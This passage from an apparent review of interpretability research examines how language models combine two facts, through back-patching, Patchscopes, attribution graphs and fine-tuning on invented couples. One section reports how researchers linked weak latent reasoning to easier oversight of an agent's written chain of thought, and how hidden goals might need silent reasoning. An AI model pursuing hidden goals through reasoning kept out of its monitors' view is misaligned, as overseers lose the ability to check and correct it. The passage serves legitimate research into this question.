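In all four LLaMA models, back-patching at t2 corrected more answers than back-patching at t1, though the advantage is tiny in two of them. The researchers think this may mean that failures arise mainly in the steps at the last position. In the Pythia models, back-patching at t1 corrected more answers.

In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at t2 mostly went from upper layers to lower ones, as the late-resolution hypothesis predicts, since the lower layers may hold facts that the upper ones lack. At t1, the best source layers were low. Biran and colleagues explain that these patches give the model a better chance of completing the first hop. In that case, the patches repair a different fault from the one in the hypothesis, where the model completes the first hop but can't use the result.

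Across models, longer delays also don't correspond to higher repair rates. Pythia 6.9B has the highest rate, 66 percent at t1, yet its bridge entity appears slightly earlier in failed questions than in solved ones. LLaMA 3 8B has the longest delay and one of the lower rates at t1. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, but if back-patching mainly corrected late resolution, we would expect some sign of it here.

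### One success among hundreds of attempts

LLaMA 2 7B's repair rate of 41 percent means that, for 41 percent of failed questions, at least one of up to 496 pairs produced the right answer. It isn't the model's chance of correcting its answer with back-patching. The researchers could recognise a successful pair only because they already knew the answer. A user who didn't know it would have no way to choose among up to 496 outputs.

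With so many attempts, even rare accidents add up. If each pair had a probability p of producing the right answer by accident, and the pairs were independent, the probability of at least one success among 496 would be

1 − (1 − p)^496

For p = 0.001 this is already 39 percent, and values of p between about 0.0008 and 0.0022 would be enough to produce rates of 32 to 66 percent. The calculation exaggerates the problem because it treats pairs as independent, when in fact copying layer 20 into layer 5 has much the same effect as copying layer 21 into layer 5. Successes also cluster in particular layers, which would be surprising if they were spread at random over all pairs.

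On the other hand, accidental success may be more likely than it sounds. Both facts are stored in the models, and Patchscopes recovered the correct answer at t2 in a third to two thirds of failed questions. If Yoko Ono is already a strong candidate, a disturbance unrelated to the second hop might be enough to rank her above the wrong answer.

The other main result has the same weakness. Biran and colleagues report that solved questions remained 100 percent correct under back-patching, but they count a solved question as correct if any pair leads to the right answer, even if every other pair leads to a wrong one. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much damage a typical patch does.

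Two controls would help interpret the repair rates. One is to make the same number of random changes to the hidden state and count how many questions they repair. The other is to use the same pair of layers, chosen in advance, for every question, and count both the answers this corrects and those it makes wrong. Biran and colleagues report neither control in the main text or the appendices. They acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to get answers, since only some patches work. They say it would become viable only with an efficient way to choose promising layers in advance.

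### Random noise, frozen states and fixed layers

Later researchers ran versions of both controls, mostly on other tasks. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) studied questions whose answers depend on a clue in the prompt. In one example, the prompt contains "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. The model must also answer whether the bank is a financial institution, and it gets credit only if both answers are right. Unrelated sentences in the prompt make the task harder.

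The researchers compare these errors to race conditions, software faults in which one process reads a result before another has finished producing it. The question tokens may read from "bank" before the model has resolved which meaning applies. In Gemma 2 9B, removing attention to the clue reduced accuracy only when done in roughly the first half of the layers, so a meaning that emerges later comes too late to affect the answer.

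Back-patching the state at "bank" raised accuracy, but Lepori and colleagues again searched for the best pair of layers separately for each pair of questions. To test whether the search alone could explain the gain, they ran a similar search with random noise. At each layer they tested, they added noise to the state 20 times and counted a success if any attempt produced two correct answers. The noise raised accuracy only slightly, far less than back-patching did. Guessing would get both yes-or-no answers right a quarter of the time, so repeated attempts could have produced many successes by chance. The small improvement from noise is therefore evidence against the search alone explaining the whole gain from back-patching.

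The noise control is still lenient, because the noise had a standard deviation of 1 or 5 percent of the values in the state, whereas back-patching replaces the entire vector. A fairer comparison would insert an equally large but irrelevant change, such as a state from another prompt.

Lepori and colleagues also tested whether back-patching works only because it gives the model more computation. In "frozen back-patching", they inserted the saved state at the target layer and at every layer up to the source layer. The state at "bank" therefore gets no extra processing, but later tokens can read it from lower layers than before. This worked about as well as ordinary back-patching, except when the target was one of the very lowest layers. For this task, making the state available earlier seems to matter more than processing it again.

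The same test could be applied to two-hop questions at t1, where it would show whether t2 benefits simply from reading about Lennon sooner. At t2 the test would be pointless because the model would always produce the same first token as in the original run. Earlier tokens can't read from the last position, so freezing the state there until the source layer leaves the rest of the pass unchanged. Any repair at t2 that changes the first token must therefore come from running layers again. Repairs at t2 were at least as common as repairs at t1 in the LLaMA models, so additional computation can't be dismissed as an explanation for two-hop recall.

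Fixing the layers in advance shrinks the benefit. In Gemma 2 9B, no single layer pair came close to the gain of more than 30 percentage points that Lepori and colleagues got by choosing layers separately for each pair of questions. Many layer pairs helped modestly, and copying late states into the earliest layers often did harm. The researchers infer that different questions need different layer pairs. That may be true, but choosing the best of many attempts would inflate the gain even if all questions needed the same layers.

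In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a fixed pair of layers on two-hop questions. They copied states from layer 15 into layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B on 1,024 questions from the MuSiQue dataset, and trained a classifier to decide which token positions to patch. Accuracy rose from 18.45 to 23.63 percent, a gain of about 53 questions. With chain of thought, the model reached 27.44 percent.

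In practice the classifier chose nearly every position, leaving out little more than the start marker, padding and full stops. The result is therefore close to that of copying the whole prompt from layer 15 to layer 8. Even after subtracting the answers that the patch spoiled, the gain is more than half the improvement from chain of thought, so a fixed patch can help with two-hop questions.

The gain is not directly comparable to the larger 41 percent that Biran and colleagues report for the same model, because the two figures have different denominators. Jan and colleagues did not restrict their test to questions for which the model knew both facts, and patching cannot supply a fact the model lacks. They also ran no random control. In smaller tests with a fixed distance of five layers, accuracy peaked with the source around layers 10 to 12 and declined with later sources.

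In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models the same tasks as text and as pictures. They copied the states at all image positions back to earlier layers, choosing the best layers once for each model and task. Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap with text. Similar patching on text prompts gave smaller gains in roughly 79 percent of cases, so extra computation alone probably doesn't account for the improvement.

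One task was to recall a fact about a person or landmark in a photograph, which resembles a two-hop question because the model first has to recognise the subject. The gains on this task were only 0.3, 2.4 and 1.8 points, and Nikankin and colleagues describe the benefit for visual factual recall as limited.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested the same kind of question in three LLaVA models, which add image processing to an existing language model. For each model, they used 100 questions that the language model answered correctly from the name but the image model got wrong from the picture. Back-patching with fixed sets of layers recovered 13 percent of the correct answers. This was no better than a baseline that took the language model's MLP outputs for the written name and inserted them at random positions, which recovered 16 percent.

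### Why running layers again might help

Biran and colleagues showed that rerunning layers can fix some two-hop failures without new facts, training or a written intermediate step. In these cases, some of what the model computed in the first run is enough to lead to the answer in the second. It is uncertain how many failures can be fixed this way, because the reported rates include any correct answers that a long search found by chance. A successful repair also doesn't explain why the first run failed.

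The late-resolution hypothesis attributes the failure to missing knowledge in the upper layers. Its best support comes from vision-language models. Venhoff and colleagues trained probes to identify the subject of a picture. In the LLaVA models, the probes succeeded only from the middle or late layers, while in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B they did well from the first layers. Gemma and Qwen also recalled facts about pictures almost as well as facts about names, whereas LLaVA-1.5-7B was correct 30 percent of the time with names and 19 percent with pictures.

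The researchers then inserted the language model's early MLP outputs for the written name at the positions where they expected the greatest effect. This recovered 35 percent of the failures, compared with 16 percent for random positions. The result fits the view that the LLaVA models recognise a glacier too late for their early MLPs to recall which country it is in. But early MLP outputs already contain facts about the subject, so the intervention may have supplied part of the answer. The two groups of models also differ greatly in how much image training they received, which could affect recall in other ways.

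Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found evidence that upper layers hold some of the knowledge needed for the second hop. They tested LLaMA 2 7B on 568 questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", and compared the scores of three candidate answers. The correct person scored highest in 52.3 percent of cases. The bridge entity scored highest in 42.4 percent, which in this example would mean ranking Mozart's mother, Maria, above her husband, Leopold.

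In these failures, information about Maria reached the last position around layer 28. Layers 28 to 31 then raised the score for Leopold, but raised Maria's more. Yu and colleagues therefore only partly agree that the model hops too late. It does have little depth left for the second fact, but the bridge entity also competes with the answer. The word order of their prompts may make this competition worse. Up to "mother", the text is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", so the model's upper layers are already preparing to output "Maria". By contrast, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" states the second relation, "spouse", before the first.

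If competition causes a failure, back-patching could repair it by giving the correct answer more chances to gain strength. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) similarly interprets the method as compensating for weak recall in the lower layers, and disputes that the two hops must occur in a strict order. The failure could also come from the mismatch in form that Balesni and colleagues propose. In that case, back-patching could repair it if the lower layers can convert Lennon's vector into a usable form.

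Each of these explanations predicts that running the model's layers again will sometimes produce the right answer, so the repair rate doesn't distinguish them. A more specific test would compare patches that rerun different layers but the same number of them. If researchers had found the fact about the marriage in layer 10 of a 32-layer model, they could rerun layers 6 to 15 in some patches and layers 16 to 25 in others. Only the patches that include layer 10 should help if missing knowledge is the problem, but both kinds should help if the model just needs more computation.

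## Evidence that the steps do not always run in order

The late-resolution hypothesis assumes that a model first identifies John Lennon and then uses his identity to find Yoko Ono. If the model can also reach Yoko Ono without identifying Lennon first, resolving the first step late won't necessarily make it fail. Biran and colleagues found the expected order on average, but they tested only two-hop questions. Later studies of longer chains and more detailed traces of individual questions both suggest that a model often has more than one route to an answer.

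### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

*Layer-Order Inversion* tests the order of the steps on MQuAKE, a dataset that lists every intermediate fact for its two- to four-hop questions. A four-hop question might ask for the capital of the native country of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The chain runs from the song to John Lennon, Yoko Ono, Japan and Tokyo.

The researchers tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions where the model got both the whole chain and each individual fact right. They used Patchscopes to read the hidden states at the end of the subject ("Imagine") and at the last token of the question. For each entity, they recorded the earliest layer whose state produced its name. The table gives the averages of these layers before any filtering.

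| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, end of subject | Final answer, last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer appears at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. The researchers call this layer-order inversion. In the example, the last token would yield "Tokyo" at about layer 4, but the end of "Imagine" would not yield "John Lennon" until about layer 6. A strict step-by-step process can't produce this order, because at layer 4 the last token can only use what other positions had computed by layer 3.

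Only one of the six rows in this comparison shows an inversion. In GPT-J, the answer to a four-hop question appears about four layers after the first bridge entity. The researchers also report no inversion for two-hop questions, the kind for which Biran and colleagues proposed late resolution.

However, individual questions vary a lot around these averages, so the expected order is only a tendency even with two hops. Among the questions for which Patchscopes found both entities in Llama 3 8B, the answer came strictly before the first bridge entity in 37 percent of two-hop questions, 46 percent of three-hop questions and 70 percent of four-hop questions.

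For four-hop questions, the order at the last token alone is completely reversed. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer appears at layer 4.24 on average, the third bridge entity at 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43. GPT-J shows the same reversal over a narrower range of layers. This reversal is weaker evidence against sequential steps, because a model could resolve the early steps at the subject and send only later results to the last token.

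### Broad recall followed by selection

To explain the inversion, the researchers extend Geva and colleagues' account of how models recall single facts. They propose that MLPs in shallow layers recall many related entities at once, and attention in deeper layers then selects the one that answers the question. They call this a probabilistic recall-and-extract framework.

Recall also depends on the context that has accumulated by each token. By the end of the example question, the words "capital", "native country" and "Imagine" might together make Tokyo a candidate, even if the model has not yet identified the performer's spouse. The researchers compare this early candidate to an intuition. The attention mask prevents it from influencing earlier tokens, but the candidate can still affect the final choice.

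The framework treats the probability of the answer as a sum over routes. For the four-hop example, it can be written roughly as

P(Tokyo) ≈ P(stepwise) × p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 + P(direct) × d + other routes

where p1 to p4 are the probabilities of recalling each next entity from the one before it, and d is the probability of getting Tokyo by direct recall. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81 for two hops but only 0.66 for four. Direct recall has no such product, so it could matter more as chains get longer. The researchers use this formula to motivate their experiments and do not estimate its terms.

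Under the framework, a model might know every individual fact and still fail for either of two reasons. Shallow layers may recall the later entities too weakly when the question is long, or deeper attention may not select the answer from the candidates. In failed questions, Patchscopes detected the later entities less often, especially at the last token. Even in deep layers, the final answer often did no better than the bridge entities, which resembles the competition that Yu and colleagues observed in LLaMA 2 7B.

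These observations don't establish what caused the failures, because we would expect the right answer to be weak in a model's states just before it gives a wrong one, whatever the reason. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested ways of strengthening early recall, which would better test whether weak recall causes the errors.

### Noise, shortcuts and causal tests

An early appearance of "Tokyo" in Patchscopes output could be a coincidence. States from shallow layers sometimes produce almost random text, which may happen to mention a common country or city. The researchers therefore scored each output by its similarity to the original question and removed the least similar 90 percent. They did this once across the whole dataset and once separately for each question.

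Without a filter, Llama 3 8B's answer to a four-hop question appeared 1.4 layers before the first bridge entity. The gap shrank to 0.2 layers with the dataset-wide filter and 0.8 with the per-question filter, but the order stayed inverted. Filtering had a much larger effect at the end of the subject, where the dataset-wide filter moved the first appearance of the final answer from layer 4.64 to layer 10.26. Much of the early evidence at that position therefore came from text that had little to do with the question.

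Similarity also can't detect every accidental match, because a text about Tokyo resembles a question about a capital whether or not the hidden state contained Tokyo. A more direct control would insert hidden states from questions with other answers and count how often "Tokyo" still appeared.

Patchscopes may also compute an answer that the original hidden state did not contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on six kinds of facts in Llama 3.1 8B. Patchscopes recovered the right answer in 38 percent of cases on average, but the same model got 64 percent right when it was given the input text and the question without the hidden states.

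Li and colleagues then trained separate models to reconstruct the input text from a single hidden state. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as Patchscopes on half of the tasks. A state can therefore preserve enough of the input for a second run to compute the answer on its own. In the four-hop case, the last token at layer 4 might contain only fragments of the question, from which the second run produces "Tokyo". The similarity filters would not remove such an output.

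To find out whether early states affect the answer, the researchers behind *Layer-Order Inversion* ran each question normally and again with random noise added to the subject's input vector. They then repeated the normal run, replacing one internal activation with its counterpart from the noisy run, and measured

effect = P(answer, normal run) − P(answer, run with the replacement)

In GPT-J, replacing shallow activations at the final tokens had a larger effect than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacements at the final tokens had much weaker effects than replacements at the subject. Shallow activations at the final tokens therefore seem to matter less in Llama 3 8B, the model whose averages show an inversion, than in GPT-J.

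The GPT-J result shows that these early states carry useful information about the subject, but not that this information is the final answer. The last token might instead be carrying the song title for later layers to process. Replacing deep attention outputs at the last token also had clear effects. This fits late selection, but a model that worked strictly step by step would also need attention to bring its result to the last token.

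Even if early decoding is genuine, it could come from a shortcut, which the researchers' filter for known single facts does not rule out. Finding a shortcut would support their framework, which treats shortcuts as a form of direct recall, but it would not show that a model can perform the second hop before the first.

Shortcuts could also explain part of the increase in inversions with chain length, because the main analysis includes only correct answers. In an invented example, the stepwise route succeeds on 40 percent of two-hop questions and 10 percent of four-hop questions, while a shortcut works on 10 percent of both. If the two succeed independently, a shortcut works for 22 percent of the correct two-hop answers and 53 percent of the correct four-hop answers, even though shortcuts work no more often overall.

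When researchers remove familiar associations, they can find the steps running in a clear order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on symbols with randomly assigned facts. The researchers replaced the state representing a bridge entity with a state for the same entity from a different fact. As training progressed, the model gave the right final answer more often after this swap, whereas random noise in the same place lowered its accuracy. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to take the steps in order, using the bridge entity. It is weaker evidence about large pretrained models, which have many more associations available.

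### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of route within a single answer. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The bridge entity is Texas.

The researchers trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs. It consists of features, which are units that are active on only a small share of inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then calculated which features influenced each other and the output on this prompt, and grouped features with similar meanings. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". But the "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly.

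Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. When the researchers instead inhibited the capital-promoting features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

The most informative test used the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Inhibiting "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activating "California" made the model answer "Sacramento". This swap changes the state without introducing Oakland, so it is good evidence that the second hop uses the bridge entity.

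The swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much came directly from Dallas. Some other substitutions needed stronger activation, particularly when the new bridge entity was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as evidence that certain mechanisms exist, and say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, they found several parallel pathways in almost every prompt they investigated.

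*ADAG* (2026) reports a related experiment on the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering a group of units labeled "Dallas Texas" left Austin as the most likely answer at 52.7 percent, followed by Oklahoma at 22.1 percent. Steering other groups, such as one for western state capitals, left Austin above 90 percent. The 52.7 percent that remained on Austin might come from another route, or the intervention may have been incomplete. The label combines the city and the state, so this result cannot separate the two hops.

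The stepwise route also appears in questions other than the Dallas one. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built 100 similar questions for Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. They used a language model to group the features and found a group for the bridge entity in 97 questions. In two of the other three, human reviewers found relevant features that this method had missed.

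The researchers lowered the probability of the correct capital by switching off the bridge-entity features, and raised it by doubling the features' activity. This happened both on questions the model had originally answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. Later layers could therefore still make some use of the bridge entity in the failed questions, where it seems to have been too weak rather than entirely too late. These questions may be unusually favourable, though, since models are known to combine facts well when the bridge entity is a country.

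### When models skip the intermediate value

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) compared many kinds of two-step tasks to see when the intermediate value appears. Some tasks required recalling facts, such as a film's director and then that director's birth year. Others required finding a word's antonym and translating it, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

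The researchers showed Llama 3 3B ten examples of each task and then a new input, without naming either step. They used the logit lens to look for the intermediate value at every layer and relevant token position. They scored each result by the reciprocal of the value's rank, so a value ranked first scored 1 and a value ranked tenth scored 0.1. The main analysis covered only questions where the model got both single steps and the combined task right.

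The scores fell largely into two groups, with 82 percent either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. When the task was to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the antonym appeared before the translation on almost every question. In the film task, the director almost never appeared. Adding 100 and doubling produced a mix of the two patterns. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first pattern compositional processing and the second direct processing.

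They then asked whether a model tends to go directly when its vectors already make the combined task simple. For each task, they looked for a single vector v that would take every input close to its answer,

u(answer) ≈ e(input) + v

where e is the vector for an input and u is the vector that the model uses to score an output token. They fitted v on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better this worked, the less often the intermediate value appeared. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers, the relationship accounted for 65 percent of the variation (r² = 0.65), and four other models gave similar results.

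This suggests that a model may learn some two-step relations as if they were single facts. However, a good fit might also partly reflect how similar the possible answers are. Birth years, for example, may have similar vectors, so a single shift v could bring many films close to the right region without identifying the right year. The correlation also doesn't show that the model uses this shift to get its answer.

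Because the logit lens can miss information, Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested their distinction by moving hidden states between tasks that share a first step. They took a state from a question asking for the German translation of one word's antonym and inserted it into a question asking for the Spanish translation of another word's antonym. This made the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym more likely, as we would expect if the state contained that antonym. For two tasks about a product's manufacturer, the effects were larger in questions where the intermediate value had been visible with the logit lens than where it had not.

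Compositional processing was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so both routes can produce correct answers. When the researchers separated the results by task, the intermediate value was often present in wrong answers too. It seemed clearer in correct answers when all tasks were combined, but they think this difference probably came from an uneven mix of tasks.

The prompts may also affect which route a model takes. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out the names of the steps to avoid encouraging compositional processing, whereas a prompt like "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" states both relations. Their results therefore don't show how often models take the direct route on questions that spell out the steps.

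### Failures that late resolution can still explain

Late resolution can still cause a failure when several routes contribute to the same answer. Suppose the route through Texas adds 4 points to Austin's score and the direct link from Dallas adds 2, while a wrong candidate, Houston, has 5. Austin wins 6 to 5. If Texas appears so late that its route adds only 1 point, Austin loses 5 to 3. The delay causes this error, but a stronger direct link or a weaker competitor would have prevented it.

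The hypothesis explains much less about questions where the model never resolves the bridge entity, or where it relies on a wrong association and does not use the bridge entity. Patel and colleagues found that strengthening the bridge entity in Gemma made the right answer more likely. In such cases, at least some later layers can still perform part of the second hop, so timing cannot be a complete barrier.

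Late resolution is most plausible for questions that combine unrelated facts, such as Greenblatt's question about technetium and the Nobel Prize, where a useful direct link is unlikely. If the model works out the year only after the layers that store the prize-winners, it is unlikely to reach the answer another way.

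## How the way facts were learned decides whether they combine

Researchers can't easily tell how a model learned that John Lennon performed "Imagine" or that he married Yoko Ono. The two facts may have appeared in one document or in thousands, together or apart, and the model may have stored each of them in several layers. To avoid this uncertainty, researchers can invent people and facts about them, teach those facts to an existing model by fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of texts), and then ask questions that require two of the new facts. The model can't get the right answer from older associations, because the people were invented for the experiment.

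In a series of such experiments, Balesni and colleagues found that the same kind of network can combine two facts in one setting and fail completely in another, even when the numbers of layers and hops stay the same.

### The two-hop curse and its revision

Balesni and colleagues first published their results in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*. They found that a model trained on A→B and B→C in separate documents fails to give C when asked about A, unless it writes out B first. The name resembles the "reversal curse" that Berglund and colleagues described earlier, in which a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn that B is A.

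In that first version, the researchers thought the failure hinted that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited in current models. If so, they reasoned, people could oversee AI agents more easily, because an agent would have to plan in its written chain of thought. They also thought hidden goals might be less dangerous, since pursuing them could require silent reasoning. As further support, they cited real-world questions, where the models they tested got no immediate answers right in more than half of the categories.

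The current version, which cites research from July 2025, has a more cautious title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. It still reports the failure with invented facts, but it now calls language models "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning" because a model can combine an invented fact with a real one. The model had learned those two facts separately too, so this result contradicts the general reading of the curse.

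Balesni and colleagues now warn that a success on real-world questions may come from memorised answers or shortcuts, and that a failure on invented ones may come from a training method unlike the one that produces leading models. They also doubt that two-hop questions are a good way to judge whether overseers can rely on written reasoning. They suggest testing this directly by having agents attempt whole tasks while another model monitors what they write.

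The table shows the main conditions they compared.

| First fact | Second fact | Where the facts appear | Immediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| invented | invented | separate training documents | at chance |
| invented | invented | the same training document | above chance |
| invented | invented | the prompt | above chance |
| invented | real | separate training documents | about 20% right |

### 693 invented couples

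For the first experiment, the researchers invented 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, and the two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

The researchers wrote up to four kinds of question and answer for each triplet: one for each of the two facts, one two-hop question with the reasoning written out, and one two-hop question with an immediate answer. They worded each one 30 ways so that the model would learn the fact and not just a particular sentence.

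For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained all four kinds. These demonstrations gave the model an incentive to learn a general method for answering two-hop questions at once. For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. The total number of training examples was therefore

(450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580

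Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models on this data: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. In the test, each prompt began with 20 solved examples. The two open models could choose only among the valid answers, so they could not lose credit for bad formatting.

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the spouse's name, though GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance.

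Accuracy alone could hide some progress. If training had moved "Showing" from two-hundredth place to second place among the candidate cities, the model would still have answered wrongly every time. The researchers therefore also measured the test loss of the two open models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer:

loss = −log p("Showing" | question about Russ)

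They compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss after shuffling the answers, so that the question about Russ might be paired with the birthplace of somebody else's spouse. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training. The models apparently assigned Showing no higher probability as the answer for Russ than for anyone else in the test.

The mix of training examples doesn't seem to be the reason. In further runs with Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed the examples with written reasoning, and then all the two-hop examples. Without the written reasoning, the model did much worse on questions that called for it, but its immediate answers stayed at chance with every mix.

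The number of two-hop questions per bridge entity may matter more. A model can get the 450 demonstrated answers right by memorising them, without learning to combine facts. In experiments with small transformers, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts determines whether a model learns to combine or to memorise. In the data for the invented couples, each bridge entity appears in only two single facts and one two-hop fact. Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that this might have put too little pressure on the models to combine facts.

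Transformers do learn to combine arbitrary facts under other conditions, as the eight-layer model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* did. Chance-level accuracy on the invented couples therefore shows only that one fine-tuning procedure failed to teach four models to combine facts, not that transformers in general can't.

### A test of the layer-order explanation

The experiment also tests one version of the depth explanation, the layer-ordering problem, in which the second fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first. If the facts were spread evenly across the layers and their order were the only obstacle, the models should have answered about half of the held-out questions correctly, or about 29 percent with the eight-layer requirement. None of the four models did better than guessing.

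So many lucky pairs would also have lowered the loss. Suppose all 243 held-out answers are different cities, and a model that can't link the facts spreads its probability evenly over them. Its loss is then ln 243, or about 5.5. If half of the pairs worked and the model answered those confidently, the average loss would fall to about 2.7. Balesni and colleagues saw no such drop, so an unlucky order of layers can't be the only obstacle.

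One objection to this argument is that fine-tuning may not spread facts evenly across layers. Both kinds of fact are about the same people, and the model learns them at the same time from similar sentences, so it might store them all in the same few layers. Hardly any pair would then be in the right order, and depth would explain the chance-level accuracy after all.

The next experiment addresses this possibility by controlling which layers can change. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, in three stages.

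1. Train on the first facts ("Russ is married to Hay") while updating only layers 0 to 12.
2. Train on the second facts ("Hay was born in Showing") while updating only layers 12 to 24.
3. Train on the two-hop questions while updating all layers.

They repeated the three training stages because a model that trains on one kind of data at a time tends to forget the others. For comparison, they trained another copy in the same stages but let all its layers change.

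With this arrangement, the test loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance, and the model still couldn't connect the two facts. If the order of storage were the only problem, the arrangement should have solved it for nearly every pair.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against the layer-order explanation. Training in stages made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with a chain of thought, so fewer pairs of facts were available to combine. The third stage also updated every layer and may have moved some of the facts to different layers.

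The researchers controlled which layers training changed, but the name may appear in other layers. If Llama recalls facts the way Geva and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-J do, training layers 0 to 12 might enrich the state at "Russ" while the unchanged layers above 20 extract "Hay" from it. The model would then have stored the first fact in layers 0 to 12 but still resolved the bridge entity too late for layers 12 to 24 to use it. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that "Hay" is present after layer 12 on held-out questions.

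So the two experiments rule out a simple accident of storage much more firmly than they rule out late resolution. Fine-tuned facts could still always surface near the top of the network, but this explanation would have to account for the other conditions, where they surface early enough for the model to combine them.

### Training the model to find the spouse internally

Balesni and colleagues also tried to make the bridge entity appear early. Ordinary training scores only the tokens a model outputs. A model that writes out its reasoning gets feedback on every step, but one that answers a two-hop question at once gets feedback only on the final city. Training therefore rewards memorising the city as much as working it out.

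The researchers therefore added a second term to the training objective,

L = L(output) + c × L(bridge)

where L(bridge) is small when the hidden state contains the bridge entity, and c sets how much this counts. They applied it after layer 10 at t1, the last token of the words that describe the bridge entity.

They tried two versions of L(bridge). The first penalised a low logit lens probability for the spouse's name. The second rewarded a hidden state that pointed in the same direction as the vector the network uses for the spouse's name as input. After trying several values, they chose c = 0.01 for the first version and c = 0.1 for the second.

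Neither version raised the accuracy of immediate answers, and the measurements explain much of this. On the training questions, L(bridge) fell to zero, so the model had learned to represent the right spouse at layer 10. On the held-out questions, the logit-lens loss was around 10 and the similarity to the input vector was around 0.2, which the researchers describe as close to chance. The model had memorised which spouse to represent for each training question but didn't represent the right spouse for new people, even though it could name their spouses when asked directly.

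The experiment therefore could not fairly test whether an early bridge entity is enough for the second hop, because none appeared on the evaluation questions. It does show that a model can satisfy extra supervision by memorising as easily as it can ordinary supervision. The added term also rewards only the first hop. Balesni and colleagues considered an objective that would reward the model for using the spouse's name in later layers, but this would need second-order gradients, which are hard to compute when training is spread across many processors.

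### Facts from the same document

The models did better when the two invented facts came from the same training document. If a document said that Russ had married Hay and then said where Hay was born, a fine-tuned model could later name the city immediately more often than chance, without seeing the document again.

In real documents, other material often separates two related facts. Balesni and colleagues imitated this by adding material to the documents Llama 3 8B was trained on. Sentences about Russ's height and the couple's climbing trips made little difference. Facts about other couples did more harm. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance with three other couples in the document, and fell to chance with ten. Even with ten, the test loss was lower for the correct answers than for shuffled ones, so they infer that the model had learned some two-hop reasoning from these documents.

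A simpler explanation is that training may create a direct link from Russ to Showing that skips Hay, because "Russ" is among the earlier words the model can use when it learns to predict "Showing" at the end of such a document. Balesni and colleagues suggested this themselves in the first version of the paper. Researchers try to exclude the same kind of shortcut from real-world benchmarks.

Direct links would also explain what happens when the text includes other couples. If a document mentions eleven couples, Russ appears alongside eleven cities, and training could link him weakly to all of them. These links would lower the loss by making the right city somewhat more likely than a city from another document, but they would rarely make it the most likely of the eleven. The lower loss would look like partial two-hop skill, although the model had learned only which names occur together.

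Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the model further on documents that state Hay was born in a different city and never mention Russ. A model that first identifies Hay should then change its answer about where Russ's spouse was born, while a model with a direct link from Russ to the answer should still output "Showing".

### An invented fact joined to a real one

The strongest evidence for latent two-hop reasoning in this work comes from combining two facts that could not have appeared in the same document. The researchers taught a model an invented fact involving a real thing, such as that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, then asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The model had learned who created Python in pretraining, from text that could not have mentioned this Kevin.

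The models answered about 20 percent of these questions correctly without writing anything down. They recalled more than 99 percent of the invented first facts and about 65 percent of the real second facts. If two known facts always combined, and if knowing one were independent of knowing the other, the expected accuracy would be

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

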